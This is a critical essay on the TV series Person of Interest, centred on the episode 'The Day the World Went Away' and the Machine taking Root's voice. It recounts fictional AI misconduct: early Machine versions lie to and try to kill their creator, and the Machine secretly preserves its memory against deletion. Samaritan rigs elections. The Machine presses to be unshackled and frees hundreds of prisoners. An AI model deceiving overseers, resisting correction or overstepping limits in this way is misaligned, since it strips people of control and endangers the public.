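# Person of Interest's "The Day the World Went Away" and the Machine's new voice

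## The Machine, Samaritan and Root before the 100th episode

"The Day the World Went Away" is the 100th episode of *Person of Interest*, a science-fiction crime drama that Jonathan Nolan created for CBS and that ran for 103 episodes between September 2011 and June 2016. CBS first broadcast the episode on 31 May 2016. In it, Root, a hacker devoted to an artificial intelligence called the Machine, dies, and the Machine begins to speak in her voice. Both events draw much of their meaning from the earlier seasons, in which the Machine could hardly speak and Root often spoke for it.

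### Nine digits

Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive software billionaire, explains the Machine in the first episode, which fans have transcribed on the Person of Interest Wiki as *Pilot*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government gave itself the power to read every email and listen to every phone. It needed a system that could pick out terrorists from all this data before they acted, so Finch built the Machine. The Machine also saw every other kind of planned crime, so he taught it to keep two lists. Events that would cause massive loss of life were "relevant" and went to the NSA or the FBI. Other crimes, such as a husband planning to kill his wife for the insurance, were "irrelevant", and the Machine erased that list every midnight.

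Finch came to regret the second list. He has a back door into the Machine, but he tells his recruit John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a burnt-out former CIA operative, that the Machine sends only a Social Security number because he would lose the back door if anyone found it. "Nine digits, that's all we get," he says. The number belongs to someone about to be involved in violence, but Finch cannot tell from it whether that person is the victim or the killer. In their first case, Finch and Reese spend most of the episode guarding a prosecutor who turns out to be running a gang of corrupt police and ordering a murder herself.

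Later episodes instead attribute the back door to Nathan Ingram, Finch's friend and business partner, who could not accept ignoring the irrelevant list. When Finch found out, he cut off Ingram's access. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* recounts that Ingram's own number came up immediately afterwards, but nobody saw it because of the script Finch had just written. Government agents arranged the bombing that killed Ingram in 2010. Finch was injured in the bombing and took over Ingram's work on the numbers.

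By season five, Team Machine also includes Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) and Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman). Shaw used to kill people on the relevant list for the government without knowing where the list came from. Fusco is a once-corrupt detective whom Reese blackmailed into helping. Carl Elias (Enrico Colantoni), a mob boss, gradually goes from enemy to ally.

### Why Finch kept the Machine closed

Finch is afraid of the Machine, and the series gives him reason to be. Flashbacks in "Prophets" (2014) show his early attempts to build it in the last months of 2001. One version added code to itself and told Finch that he had written that code. Another broke into Ingram's computer and ignored Finch's commands. When Finch refused to let a third version out, it burned a server and tried to kill him by removing the oxygen from the room. *The Machine*, an entry on the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki,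 counts 43 versions, one of which learned to care about people.

Finch restricted even that one. He allowed no remote access, so that no hacker could take control of it. In 2006 he added the harshest restriction. Every midnight the Machine deletes itself, and 1.618 seconds later it restores its core code and the relevant numbers, but no other memories. Ingram thought this was cruel. Finch answered that letting the Machine grow past its programming was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". He also had a more personal fear, because the Machine had started to show an attachment to him and had even arranged for him to meet Grace, the woman he later hoped to marry.

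The Machine gets around the nightly deletion of its memory. In "Zero Day" (2013), Finch and Root look for Ernest Thornhill, the head of a company, and discover that the Machine invented him. His office staff, who applied online and don't know what the job is for, spend their days typing apparent gibberish that is actually the Machine's encrypted memory. The Machine prints it out each night before the deletion and pays them to type it back in the next day.

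"You killed it every night," Root tells Finch. Gizmodo's recap agrees with her, calling the Machine "clearly a form of life". The events on screen support a slightly weaker claim, that the Machine wants its memory to continue badly enough to pay people to preserve it. Finch and Root never quite agree on whether there was anyone there to kill.

A Machine under limits like these is a closed system, in which Finch restricts who can command it and what it may do unasked. Some of the limits fell at the end of season two. Finch had hidden code in the Machine that would free it to protect itself if it was attacked. When a virus attacked it, the Machine moved itself out of its government facility to a place that even he did not know. Even so, it kept ringing payphones with nine digits. Nolan offered a reason in an interview from early 2014, Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the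 Machine really is*. He said the Machine "honors the terms of the relationship that Finch wanted", while keeping quite different terms with Root. He compared it to the CIA of 1959, where one group plotted to kill Fidel Castro and another down the hallway courted him. So the makers did not think of the Machine as having one settled personality.

### Samaritan

Samaritan, the rival AI, began at the NSA, where Arthur Claypool, a university friend of Finch's, worked on it until Congress shut the project down. Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* cites Claypool's account that Samaritan became conscious because he made it erase its memory repeatedly. The reviewer speculates, plausibly, that Finch's nightly deletions of the Machine's memory may have caused the awareness they were meant to prevent.

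John Greer (John Nolan), a disillusioned British ex-spy who runs a private intelligence firm called Decima Technologies, steals Samaritan's code and gets the system switched on at the end of season three. To do this, he secretly builds up a violent anti-surveillance group and stages a bombing in its name, which frightens the government into giving him its data feeds.

Samaritan has none of the Machine's restrictions. It gives its operators everything it collects and concludes, and they can direct it at any target. It also acts without their instructions. In "Prophets" it rigs an election for governor, and its assassin then kills the winner so that a more useful deputy takes office. *This Is the Next World*, critic Abigail Nussbaum's essay for PopMatters, gives other examples: spyware on schoolchildren's computers, newspapers bought and sold to get rid of troublesome journalists, and a small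 town whose whole government Samaritan rearranges to hide a factory for brain implants. Once Samaritan is running, Greer asks it what its commands are, so he is not its master.

Finch's team survives because Root and Shaw smuggle seven doctored servers into Samaritan's hardware. The servers make Samaritan ignore the team's new false identities, so each member is safe as long as their cover holds. Finch lives as a college professor and Reese as a police detective, and they work the numbers from a disused subway station.

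### Payphones, screens and a woman with an implant

For most of the first two seasons, the Machine communicates in fragments. A payphone rings, and Finch hears coded book titles and authors' initials. The books' library classification numbers combine to form a Social Security number. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Finch or one of his people can also speak into a camera. A red light blinks while the Machine works on the request, and the reply comes by phone. Viewers see more than the characters do, since many scenes play from the Machine's point of view, as camera footage with coloured boxes round people's heads and typed transcripts of their speech. The Machine also uses on-screen text with Finch. When he restarts it in season five and asks "Can you see me?", it opens a command prompt and fills it with code.

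Root objected to this silence from the start. Born Samantha Groves in a small Texas town, she saw a man drive off with her friend in 1991 and told the librarian, who called her a liar. The friend never came back. Two years later Root framed the man for stealing from a drug lord, who had him killed, and she went on to become a hacker and contract killer. She kidnaps Finch at the end of season one because she has worked out what he built. She tells him that people are selfish and stupid through no fault of their own, since nobody designed them: "We're just bad code." She sees the Machine as rational and beautiful by design, and says Finch "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and gave it to corrupt men.

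In "God Mode", the season-two finale of May 2013, Root gets part of what she wants. The virus crashes the Machine, which then phones a library payphone and grants whoever answers a day of full access. Finch splices the line so that Root and Reese both get the call. *Person of Interest: God Mode* (2024), a recap on the discussion site MetaFilter, records that the Machine asks each of them "Can you hear me?" and then steers them past gunmen with directions as brief as "3 o'clock". The Machine can therefore produce spoken words, but it does not yet hold a conversation.

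Root follows the directions to the nuclear site where the government kept the Machine and finds the room empty. She is about to shoot Finch when Shaw shoots her, and Finch has her committed to a psychiatric hospital. When a payphone rings there, she hears the same question and answers, "Absolutely."

That call begins Root's work as the analog interface, the human through whom the Machine speaks and acts. She is an odd choice because she has murdered so many people. Nussbaum's PopMatters essay interprets the choice as an attempt to reform her. Root tells her doctor that she and the Machine are arguing about "methodology", which in this reading means arguing about whether human beings deserve compassion. Finch does not trust the arrangement and keeps Root locked in his library for a while.

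In "Aletheia" (January 2014), the Machine frees Root so that she can rescue Finch and Shaw. Control, the official who runs the government's side of the programme, captures Root, tortures her and destroys the hearing in her right ear. Root then gets a knife, puts Control in the chair and speaks as the Machine. Through Root, the Machine tells Control that she belongs to it and must stop pursuing its agents. When Control asks what it wants, it answers, "To save you." When she asks from what, Root giggles and says, "Isn't she the best?"

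More than two years before the 100th episode, viewers already had trouble distinguishing Root's words from the Machine's. Gizmodo's reviewer could not tell how much of what Root said to Control came from the Machine, and suspected that calling the Machine "she" was Root's own invention. The Person of Interest Wiki takes the pronoun to be the Machine's wish. Nolan told Gizmodo that Root was channelling one version of the Machine among many, and that this did not invalidate what she said to Control.

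In "/" (March 2014), usually written out as "Root Path", the Machine sends Root to protect a janitor, Cyrus Wells. She admits to Finch, but not to Wells, that she caused the deaths of Wells's closest friends years ago. She makes a doctor fit a device in her deafened ear so that the Machine can reach her even when Greer's men jam the signal. She asks Finch how badly he had to break the Machine to make it care so much about people. He replies that caring is what made it work, and that he would like to teach her to care too.

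Root turns him down that day, but by the end of the season she is one of the team. Amy Acker, who plays Root, said in Gizmodo's *Amy Acker Tells Us About The Evolution Of Root* that the Machine was teaching Root about humanity while Root was becoming more like a machine. Acker enjoyed speaking through the Machine and getting to "speak as her", but she did not think of Root as a puppet, because the Machine gave Root pieces of a puzzle and left her to fit them together.

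### "If-Then-Else"

The Machine predicts people by modelling them, and "If-Then-Else" (January 2015) shows it doing so. Samaritan has attacked the stock market. Finch, Reese, Root and Fusco go into the exchange to repair the damage, and Greer's gunmen trap them in a break room. Shaw is across town on a subway train with a man wearing a bomb. Root asks the Machine for help, the picture freezes, and the words "evaluating strategies" appear. Most of the episode then takes place inside the Machine's simulations, which branch like a tree and take a fraction of a second of real time.

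In the first simulation the team splits up and Finch dies. In the second the two pairs swap jobs. A wounded Reese blows himself up with a grenade, and Root tells Shaw that she loves her before she is killed. The Machine composed that declaration as a forecast of what Root would say, and it works as drama because it sounds exactly like her. The third plan keeps everyone together and avoids killing, but it leaves the team a 2.07% chance of surviving the fight for the elevator. With no time left, the Machine picks it. The odds rise to 22.48% when Shaw arrives with explosives, but then the elevator jams, and someone has to press an override button across the hall. Shaw kisses Root, shuts the elevator gate between them and goes to press the button. As the doors close, the others watch a Samaritan agent shoot Shaw.

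The episode also flashes back to 2003, when Finch teaches the Machine chess in a park. At the end he tells it that he dislikes the game, which comes from an age when people thought some lives were worth more than others. "Real people aren't pieces," he says, and the Machine must never sacrifice them as if they were. Nussbaum argues in PopMatters that the Machine lives through every branch it rejects and feels each loss. The episode shows the branches, but the feeling is her inference, and the series returns to that question in its last episodes.

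### Spring 2016

At the end of season four, Samaritan hunts the Machine down in the power grid, and Finch and Root compress its core code into a briefcase. In the season-five premiere they unpack it on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles, but it is damaged and has lost its sense of time. As a result, it relives the 42 times Finch shut down its predecessors as if they were happening now, classifies its friends as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch wins it over by showing it, one by one, the people they have saved together.

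For a few episodes the rebuilt Machine is an open system, which keeps its memories and answers the team's questions directly. Finch has closed it again by the 100th episode. Root wants it to fight Samaritan, but Finch refuses, even though the Machine is badly outmatched. When he and Root set small copies of the two systems against each other on an isolated laptop, the Machine's copy lost more than ten billion times. Meanwhile, Samaritan has spread a lethal flu to make people hand over their DNA when they come for the vaccine.

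Shaw turns out to be alive. Samaritan's people have held her for most of a year and put her through about 7,000 simulations designed to make her betray the team. When she escapes, she cannot be sure that the escape is real. In "Sotto Voce" she returns to New York and threatens to shoot herself rather than put Root in danger. Root says that if she does, they will both die, and Shaw lowers the gun. Reese and Finch finally tell Fusco what the Machine is, and the five of them meet by the East River, together for the first time since the stock exchange. CBS aired that episode on 30 May 2016 and "The Day the World Went Away" the next night.

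## What happens in the episode, scene by scene

Andy Callahan and Melissa Scrivner Love wrote "The Day the World Went Away", and Frederick E. O. Toye directed it. The episode shares its title with a Nine Inch Nails song that plays near the end. Detailed recaps on Person of Interest Wiki (*Episode 510*) and the entertainment site Showbiz Junkies give the same order of events.

### The café and the locked system

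Finch sits in a café talking to the Machine. He has imagined his own death so often that it feels like a memory, and he wants to know whether his friends survive in any future the Machine can foresee. It doesn't answer. A waitress brings his order and says how nice it is to see him again. He tells her she must be thinking of someone else and hurries out.

She had identified Finch correctly. He had taken Grace there on their first date, ten years earlier. Samaritan can now search old surveillance footage, so his return visit is enough to expose his cover, though Finch only works this out later.

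Root is waiting for Finch at the subway station. He is about to close the Machine again, and she thinks this will get them all killed. She says they have the most powerful ally in the world, but he is too high-minded to let it help, so they will end up as "the most principled corpses in Potter's Field", the burial ground for the unclaimed dead.

Then she turns to what he owes the Machine. "You don't name something you may have to kill," she tells him, and he has already killed some forty earlier versions. She calls the Machine his child and says that it will die with nobody to mourn it, and that he never gave it a real voice to ask him whether things had to end like this.

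Finch replies, "I imagined one day that it might wish to choose one for itself." The Workprint's *Person of Interest* review, which quotes the argument at length, flatly rejects this answer. The rest of the episode gives it more support, since the Machine does choose a voice and Finch does nothing to prevent it. But he answers only part of Root's accusation. She also asked whether he was keeping the Machine in a state where he could kill it, and in the same scene he sits down at the computer and locks the system, taking away most of the Machine's freedom to act.

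According to VG Culture HQ, Finch admits that he locked himself out of the Machine because he feared its misuse even by people like him and Root, who have an urge to fix and control others. Root has no good reply, but she hardly needs one, because her argument is that Samaritan has no limits and is winning, and Finch's restraint does nothing to stop it.

As soon as he has locked the system, the Machine sends out a new number, and it is his.

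### A defence that only Finch can switch on

Reese and Root get Finch out of his college office just before Samaritan's gunmen reach it. Finch does not want the others to take risks for him. Reese tells him, "I'm just protecting a number, Harold. It's what you hired me to do." AfterEllen's *"Person of Interest" recap (5.09 & 5.10)* criticizes Finch for repeating this objection throughout the episode without ever seriously trying to stop his friends or give himself up.

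At the safe house they join Shaw, Fusco and Elias. Shaw suspects that her own return led Samaritan to them. Before the group splits up, Root takes Finch aside and confesses that, while the system was still open, she added code that would let the Machine defend itself. It will work only if Finch activates it.

Root has wanted to set the Machine free since season one, and she could have armed it without telling anyone. The Workprint's reviewer thinks her choice to let Finch decide shows how much she has changed, because she now respects him as much as she respects her god. Finch himself once hid code in the Machine that freed it when a virus attacked, but Root's code has no automatic trigger, so the Machine has to wait for Finch to ask, whatever Samaritan does to it.

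So Finch remains in charge, with Root's consent. But if he dies, or if Samaritan locks him away, nobody else can switch the defences on. As Amy Acker said in TV Insider's *Person of Interest's Amy Acker on Root's New Beginning*, "Basically, Harold has to live." Everything Root does for the rest of the episode follows from the need to keep him alive.

### Elias's truce and Greer's offer

Elias takes Finch to the Brighton Beach high-rises where Reese once protected Elias, when the team still thought Elias was a harmless schoolteacher. Two gangs are fighting over the place. Elias still has enough authority to call in a favour, and the gangs agree to stop for a day. But Samaritan notices that the violence has suddenly stopped and concludes that someone is hiding there.

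Around this time, Elias tells Finch that Finch is the one people should be afraid of. Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Jonathan Nolan, recalled the line in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Secrets Behind Episode 100* and said it carried weight coming from a man with Elias's power. Elias gets Finch down to the street, shooting at Samaritan's agents on the way. As they reach their getaway car, two more agents shoot Elias in the head. Finch is too shocked to move, and the agents push him into another car.

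Meanwhile, Reese and Fusco have followed a lead to a front company and had to fight their way out. They arrive too late, and Reese closes Elias's eyes. A neighbourhood boy who respected Elias has photographed the car, and the Machine traces its number plate to a parking garage.

Greer is waiting there for Finch. He explains that Samaritan wants to recruit Finch, who built the Machine, rather than kill him. Greer knows Finch will refuse now but expects him to change sides willingly in time, and plans to lock him away until he does. Greer's men are moving Finch to another car when Root and Shaw drive in.

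During the gunfight, Root tries to cheer Shaw up. After thousands of Samaritan's simulations, Shaw still cannot trust that she is in the real world. Citing Schrödinger, Root tells her that the universe is fundamentally made of shapes, not matter, so the real world is a kind of simulation anyway. Shaw regrets confiding in her. Root adds that if they are only noise in the system, "we might as well be a symphony." Shaw complains that this is a bad time to flirt, but she smiles.

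When a Samaritan vehicle with a mounted gun turns up, Shaw says she will hold it off. In their last conversation in person, Root refuses to lose Shaw again, and Shaw threatens to shoot Root if she doesn't get Finch to safety.

### The conversation in the car

While driving, Root tries once more to persuade Finch to let the Machine fight. He answers that the war is already over and calls the mayhem "an extinction burst," a psychology term for the way a behaviour can flare up just before it dies out. The contests on the laptop support his view.

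Root talks about the dead instead. She says the Machine has to know people to predict them, and the more it watches someone, the better it knows them. She names Nathan Ingram, Elias and Joss Carter, a police detective on the team who died in season three. "They're all still in there," she tells him. By now the Machine also simulates the living members of the team.

The vehicle with the gun catches up, and Root asks Finch to pass her the .338. He doesn't know which one that is, so she tells him it is the really big one and asks for a hair scrunchie as well. She climbs through the sunroof, steers with one foot and shoots the hood off their pursuers' car, which crashes and explodes. Then she drops back into her seat and resumes the conversation. She tells Finch that this is the next world, the one he built, and that nobody in it dies "as long as the Machine lives". She says she trusts him to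 know what to do when the time comes, but that they cannot win the way they are fighting now.

TV Insider prints Finch's remark about the extinction burst as his answer to this last speech. In both recaps, he insists before the shooting starts that the war is lost, so Root probably speaks last.

The last three episodes take up whether a model of a dead person is in any sense that person. In the car, the idea mainly gives Root a new argument against restraint. If she is right, the Machine holds all that remains of Ingram, Carter and Elias, and Finch would lose them a second time by letting Samaritan destroy it. Finch could accept this and still think the fight hopeless. They agree that the team is losing, but Root concludes that they should change the rules, while Finch only wants to stop before more people die.

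### Blackwell's shot

The Machine has been guiding Root through the chase. Samaritan, planning further ahead, has sent Jeff Blackwell with a rifle to a rooftop on her route. Blackwell, a former criminal Samaritan recruited this season, isn't entirely comfortable with the work. He aims at Finch. Root sees him and swerves, and the bullet hits her.

Reviews disagree on whether Root meant to take the bullet. TVLine's *Person Of Interest's Amy Acker* (2016) describes her "darting herself into the path" of it. Uproxx's *Did 'Person of Interest' do right by last night's casualty?* says she swerved deliberately, giving up her life for Finch's. AfterEllen is less sure, because a driver who learns of a sniper at the last moment might swerve just to spoil his aim. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) goes further and blames a stray bullet. It also describes the shot most carefully, as a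 bullet, a swerving car, and then Root hunched over.

The shot can't have been "stray", since Blackwell was aiming at the car and at the man beside Root. It is harder to tell whether she swerved to sacrifice herself or to dodge, because the swerve would look the same. Plageman told TVLine that Root "makes the sacrifice" to save the Machine's father, and Acker describes it the same way, so the makers intended a sacrifice. That also fits Root's knowledge that the code is useless without Finch. A viewer judging by the images alone could reasonably remain in doubt.

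Finch asks Root if she is hit, and she lies that she is fine. They come to a police roadblock, and he decides to take his chances with the NYPD. From the back of a police car, he watches officers try to get Root out of her car. She doesn't respond. An ambulance takes her to hospital, and the episode never shows her die.

### "I wasn't talking to you"

At the precinct, Finch's fingerprints bring in the FBI, which wants him for treason dating back to 1974. An agent questions him, but Finch pays little attention.

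"I have played by the rules for so long," Finch says. He mostly means his own rules, which he also built into the Machine and which he now thinks he was wrong to believe in. TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses on Finch's New Mindset, Root's Evolution* summarises his choice: he can let his friends die, let hope die and let the world suffer for the sake of those rules, or he can let the Machine do what it must to beat Samaritan. Then he says, "I'm going to kill you." He still has to decide how far he will go and how many of his own rules he will break.

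The agent warns Finch that threatening a federal officer will add to the charges. Finch says, "I wasn't talking to you," and looks up at the surveillance camera.

The Workprint's reviewer at first thought Finch was talking to the Machine, and decided only on a second viewing that he meant Samaritan. The recaps all take it to be Samaritan, which fits the plot, since Finch has no reason to kill the Machine just when he needs it. The confusion is understandable because he is speaking into a camera and threatening to kill an artificial intelligence, and for years the only one he worried about having to kill was his own.

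Finch doesn't know that Root is dead when he makes the threat, though Uproxx attributes it to grief and rage over her death. The episode-by-episode review blog Mark Watches correctly places his decision before he learns of her death and after he sees Elias die. He has also seen Root unconscious, so he must fear for her life. Nolan told TVLine that the writers wanted "an avalanche of grief and loss" bearing down on Finch, which describes Finch's state of mind better than any single death could.

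### The payphone and the jailbreak

An FBI agent is walking Finch back to the cells when another officer distracts the agent. A payphone rings nearby. Finch guesses who is calling and answers.

"Can you hear me?" asks Root's voice. The Machine once opened its call to Root in the psychiatric hospital with the same words.

"Root?" says Finch. AfterEllen notices that he is at last using the name she chose for herself.

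"No, Harold. I chose a voice."

Church (2016), in *Person of Interest 100th Episode Review*, describes a split second of joy before the meaning sinks in. The Machine never says that Root is dead. It could presumably imitate her voice while she was alive, but Finch understands at once that it would not have done so. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* review points out that nobody in the episode says "Root is dead", and that some fans were soon arguing that she had survived. However, the episode shows Fusco standing over her body in the morgue. He calls Reese with the news, and Shaw reads it in Reese's face.

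Finch asks the Machine whether it can get him out. "You created me; I can do anything you want me to," it replies. The Workprint takes this request as the moment Finch uses Root's code, and the Machine's answer fits that reading because it still presents its power as something for him to use. The Machine has picked its own voice, but it has waited for him to ask before acting.

Then the Machine cuts the power, and Finch and hundreds of prisoners walk out. Uproxx puts the number at 600 and adds that they could now endanger ordinary people like those the team used to protect.

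Reviewers mostly hold Finch responsible. Doux Reviews complains that he has released hundreds of violent people just to get away from the FBI, and AfterEllen sees him rejecting limits and briefly becoming Root. This is partly fair, but in the recaps he asks only to get out, and the Machine chooses how. It evidently does not count the danger to the public as a reason to look for another way. Reese and Shaw were already on their way to break him out. The rescue is quick and effective, but it is also a good example of what Finch had feared, and it comes on the day he gives up some of his restraint.

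Shaw asks Reese outside the darkened building why the Machine sent them Finch's number and not Root's. The team had assumed from the start that Finch was the victim, and he was in danger, since Samaritan's people kidnapped him and Blackwell tried to shoot him after they lost him again. But Reese reasons that Samaritan didn't want Finch dead as long as it could capture him, which leaves Finch as the perpetrator. "I think it was warning us what he might do to them," Reese says.

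## Whether the voice is Root: the last three episodes and the makers' account

Root told Finch in the car that nobody dies while the Machine lives. With gunmen behind her, she didn't lay out the full argument, but it was roughly that the Machine has to build models of people to predict them. In this view, if its model of someone is good enough, the model will say and do whatever she would have said and done, so she is still there in the model when her body dies.

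CBS broadcast "Synecdoche" on 7 June 2016, ".exe" on 14 June and "return 0" on 21 June. The Machine uses Root's voice in all three episodes, and each gives some reason to believe or doubt that the voice is Root.

### How much of a person a prediction needs

The Machine starts from the same premise as Root. In "return 0", as TV Tropes' *return 0* transcribes it, the Machine explains that it could predict people only by understanding them. It broke their lives into moments, looked for what connected those moments, and found that the last was often the most revealing. Nolan went further, telling TV Insider in an interview about the 100th episode that to predict people, the Machine must "very literally create them inside itself".

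However, understanding someone is much less than creating them. The Person of Interest Wiki reproduces the Machine's on-screen analysis of a man called Wayne Kruger in two short columns. One lists what would make him a victim, such as how easily an enemy could find him and how well he could defend himself, and the other lists what would make him a killer, such as motive and capability. The Machine could produce a useful number from a checklist like that without recording any more about Kruger than an insurance form does.

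The Machine also simulates whole scenes in advance, as it did in "If-Then-Else", but according to the Wiki, it can simplify those simulations to run them faster. It then keeps only what the prediction needs, so Root's argument does not work for everyone the Machine watches. It works better for Root, because she had the Machine in her ear for years and nobody gave it more to build a model from.

### 99.6%

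In the episode "Synecdoche", Reese and Fusco watch from a distance as gravediggers bury Root in a potter's field, under a stone with a number and no name. TV Tropes' *Synecdoche* decodes the number as 3 May 2013, the day in the story when the Machine first spoke to her.

Finch is not at the burial. He is driving across the country, planning to destroy Samaritan, and the Machine keeps him company in Root's voice. He finds this so painful that he tells it to stop, and it changes to the voice of his old earth science teacher.

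The Workprint's *Person of Interest* review transcribes much of the conversation between Finch and the Machine. Finch doesn't expect the Machine to understand the loss of "Miss Groves". It replies that it does, because it loved her, and that he taught it how. It says he taught it to see everyone, and "what is love if not being seen". It watched Root die 12,483 times in the seconds before her death, while it searched for a way to save her. It then tells him that its "approximation of Samantha Groves" is 99.6% accurate, that the two are "virtually indistinguishable", and that it finds comfort in this.

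The number is right. TV Tropes gives it in a separate transcription of the scene, and so does a roundtable on the fan site Nice Girls TV. Acker told TV Insider about 99% and IGN 99.9% (2016), but she seems to have been half remembering the same line.

It is much harder to say what the 99.6% accuracy of the Machine's model of Root measures, and Finch doesn't ask. If it is the chance that the model makes a given choice as Root would have, the model is wrong about once in 250 choices. If the errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting 250 in a row right, and anyone who talks for an hour makes more choices than that. If the figure instead measures something like speech patterns, the model could be almost perfect in conversation and still be wrong about whom Root would die for.

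On either reading, "indistinguishable" describes what other people can detect. The Workprint's reviewer noticed a difference immediately. She found this Root calmer and softer, "almost childlike", without the real one's enthusiasm. When the voice switched to the teacher's, she decided that the Machine could sound and think like Root but "isn't Root". The flat delivery doesn't prove much, since the Machine might be speaking gently to a grieving man. The switch is better evidence, because it shows that the Machine can stop using Root's voice when the listener objects.

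The Machine's own words about Root are better evidence still. Speaking in her voice, it refers to her as "her" and in the past tense, and it says that it couldn't save her. It grieves for her as someone who is gone and takes comfort in how closely its model resembles her. If the model were Root, the Machine would have had her safe all along. It would also have killed her more than twelve thousand times while trying to rescue her, and nothing it tells Finch suggests that it sees the simulations that way.

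Root has a reply in what she told Shaw about shapes. If a person is a shape too, a pattern that brains and computers can both carry, then the Machine carries Root to within 0.4%. But it already carried her while she was alive. The Root who died in one branch of "If-Then-Else" existed at the same time as the Root waiting in the stock exchange for instructions. There were two Roots on the pattern view, and the one in the car is dead. That might not have bothered Root, who never seemed to care much about her own body, but someone who wanted that particular woman back would have good reason to mind.

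Finch minds the voice but gives in. According to TV Tropes, he admits to missing it, so the Machine keeps it. The Machine thanks him with a flirtatious joke, as Root would have done, and he almost smiles.

### What the Machine asks of Finch

In "Synecdoche" the Machine asks Finch to open the system. It tells him that it has to watch millions of people caught in cycles of violence and can do almost nothing for them. It says he built it to help, "and yet you shackle me".

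TV Tropes compares the scene to the AI box experiment, a game in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. A dead friend's voice would help considerably in that game, but it doesn't establish whether Root or the Machine is asking. Root wanted the Machine free, so an accurate model of her would ask for freedom, but the Machine gives its own reasons, which would make sense whoever's voice it used.

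Finch tells the Machine about Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind Freon, which made refrigerators safer but turned out to destroy the ozone layer. He thinks of the Machine as a similar mistake and counts it among his crimes. He has turned down surgery that would ease his pain because he thinks he deserves it. So he more or less says no, and steals a computer virus called ICE-9 instead. The Machine warns him about the collateral damage but helps him anyway. When a guard stops them, Finch threatens to have the man's daughter moved down the heart transplant list. TV Tropes holds both Finch and the Machine responsible for the threat.

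ICE-9 will destroy the Machine as well as Samaritan. In ".exe" the Machine asks Finch whether he regrets creating it, as TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* puts it, and shows him the world as it would have been without it. The Workprint's review of ".exe" gives the Machine's confidence in these simulations as 96.8%, which is separate from the figure for the accuracy of its version of Root. In the simulated world, Ingram is alive and rich, but Finch has never met Grace. Carter is alive, and Fusco is a disgraced drunk. Reese saves Jessica, the woman he loved, but she sees the darkness in him and turns him away, and he kills himself. Shaw still kills for the government. The Machine points out that she would never have met Root, and Finch adds, "Or lost her."

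Finch concludes that this world is neither better nor worse, just different. The Machine asks, "Are you sure, Harold?" (quoted in Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* review of the episode), and shows him one more scene. In that scene, as TVmaze's *.exe Recap* describes it, Samaritan rules unopposed and Root works for Greer. A senator has begun to complain, and Root calls people like him bad code and says she'll take care of him.

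This Root is a problem for the idea that people survive as simulations. The Machine presumably built her from the same knowledge as the Root whose voice it uses, but gave her a different past. If being simulated is enough to exist, then she exists too, and the Machine brought a murderer to life to make a point and stopped simulating her when the scene ended. It is easier to believe that she was only a forecast. But then the other model needs something more than accuracy to be a person, and Root's argument doesn't supply it.

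Finch still hesitates over the virus because he once promised never to hurt the Machine again. It tells him that breaking the promise will help fulfil a larger one. The virus needs a spoken password, "Dashwood". The Machine has known the password all along, and according to the Wiki it could have set off the virus without Finch, but it leaves the choice to him, saying only "Eight letters. Your decision".

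Root might not have done the same. Acker told TV Insider that keeping the Machine safe was always Root's "number one priority", and Doux Reviews says Root died so that her god might live. By Root's own argument, killing the Machine would also kill Ingram, Carter, Elias and herself. A model that matched Root to within 0.4% should at least have objected. One can answer that Root trusted Finch to decide and might have given way in the end. The simpler explanation is that the Machine is making its own decision, for the sake of the people it was built to protect.

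The Machine still sounds like Root when it makes small talk. It calls Reese "the Big Lug", and it jokes about reunions after Finch has nearly suffocated. When Finch talks to Samaritan about the Machine, he says, "Her purpose has been constant." The Workprint's reviewer was delighted that he had finally said "her".

### The arrow

Shaw first hears the voice in "return 0", beside Root's grave, where Samaritan's people have dug up the body to get at the implant. Person of Interest Wiki's *return 0* describes Shaw as surprised and confused, and the Machine introduces itself as "Big Sister".

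By that night the virus is shutting the Machine down. Shaw and Fusco have escaped the subway station by train with Blackwell as their prisoner, and Shaw notices that his gun takes the same round that killed Root. She asks the Machine whether he did it, but the Machine won't tell her. AfterEllen's *"Person of Interest" recap (5.13)* quotes Shaw's complaint, "You've got her bad timing, too", and notes that Shaw then has to remind herself that she isn't talking to Root.

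The Machine also tells Shaw what Root thought of her. Shaw has always thought there was something wrong with her because she doesn't feel things as other people do, but Root thought that was what made her beautiful. Root wanted her to know that if Shaw were a shape, she would be "a straight line, an arrow". Shaw cries a little and wipes away the tears.

The sources differ on where these words come from. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* calls them a final message from Root, as if she had left it with the Machine. In TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, the Machine offers only something it *thinks* Root wanted to say. If Root dictated the message, the Machine only had to relay it, but if the Machine worked it out, its model of Root has produced a new and very intimate sentence in her manner, and Shaw recognises it. It seems more likely that the Machine worked it out, because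 the arrow picks up the talk of shapes that Root began in the garage, and she had little time afterwards to leave instructions. She did have the Machine in her ear during the chase, so she could have dictated the message then.

In either case the Machine refers to Root as "she". It doesn't pretend to be Root, even for a minute to comfort a woman who was half ready to believe it.

AfterEllen's critic doesn't want to rule on whether the Machine is "really" Root, but she thinks Shaw has better reason than most people to accept it as at least partly Root. After Samaritan's simulations, Shaw remembers thousands of things that never happened, so a Root without a body is "about as real as anything else". The critic adds that Root had described herself and Shaw as a dynamic, and that a dynamic can continue in more than one kind of reality.

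This is persuasive about why the message moves Shaw so much, but her time in the simulations could just as well have taught her the opposite. Samaritan repeatedly used a convincing Root against her, and Shaw shot herself each time rather than kill Root. In "Synecdoche" she keeps feeling behind her ear for the chip that would prove she is still in a simulation. She wants the world to be fake, because then Root would be alive somewhere outside it. So the difference between a simulated Root and the real one matters a great deal to Shaw.

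A week after the Machine shuts down, Shaw finds Blackwell packing his bags. She tells him that good people taught her the value of life, and he points out that they wouldn't want her to kill him. "You're right. But they're all dead," she says, and shoots him. As far as she knew, the Machine was gone by then too, so her answer doesn't rule out Root's argument. But Shaw doesn't talk like someone who thinks she spoke to Root on the train.

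### What the Machine learned

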